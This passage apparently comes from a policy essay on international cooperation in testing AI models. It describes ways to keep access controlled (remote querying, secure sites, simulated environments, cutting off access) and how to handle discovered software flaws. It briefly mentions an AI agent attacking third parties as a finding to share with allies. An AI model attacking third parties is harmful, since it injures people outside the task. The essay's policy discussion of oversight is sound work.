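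A partner can also take part in a sensitive test without holding the model. It could send its questions to the lead, which would run them and return the results, or have its staff visit a secure site. If the tester needs only inputs and outputs, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and cut off access if something looks wrong. Testing agents in simulations instead of giving them live internet access would also prevent many accidents.

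These precautions protect less well against a friendly intelligence service that wants to keep a newly discovered software flaw for its own use. Partners could agree to report such flaws to the software's maker, but a government that valued a flaw highly might break the agreement undetected. So the United States may reasonably withhold some findings until the maker has released a fix. It has much less reason to withhold the fact that an agent attacks third parties, which an ally needs to know before letting the model use its public services.
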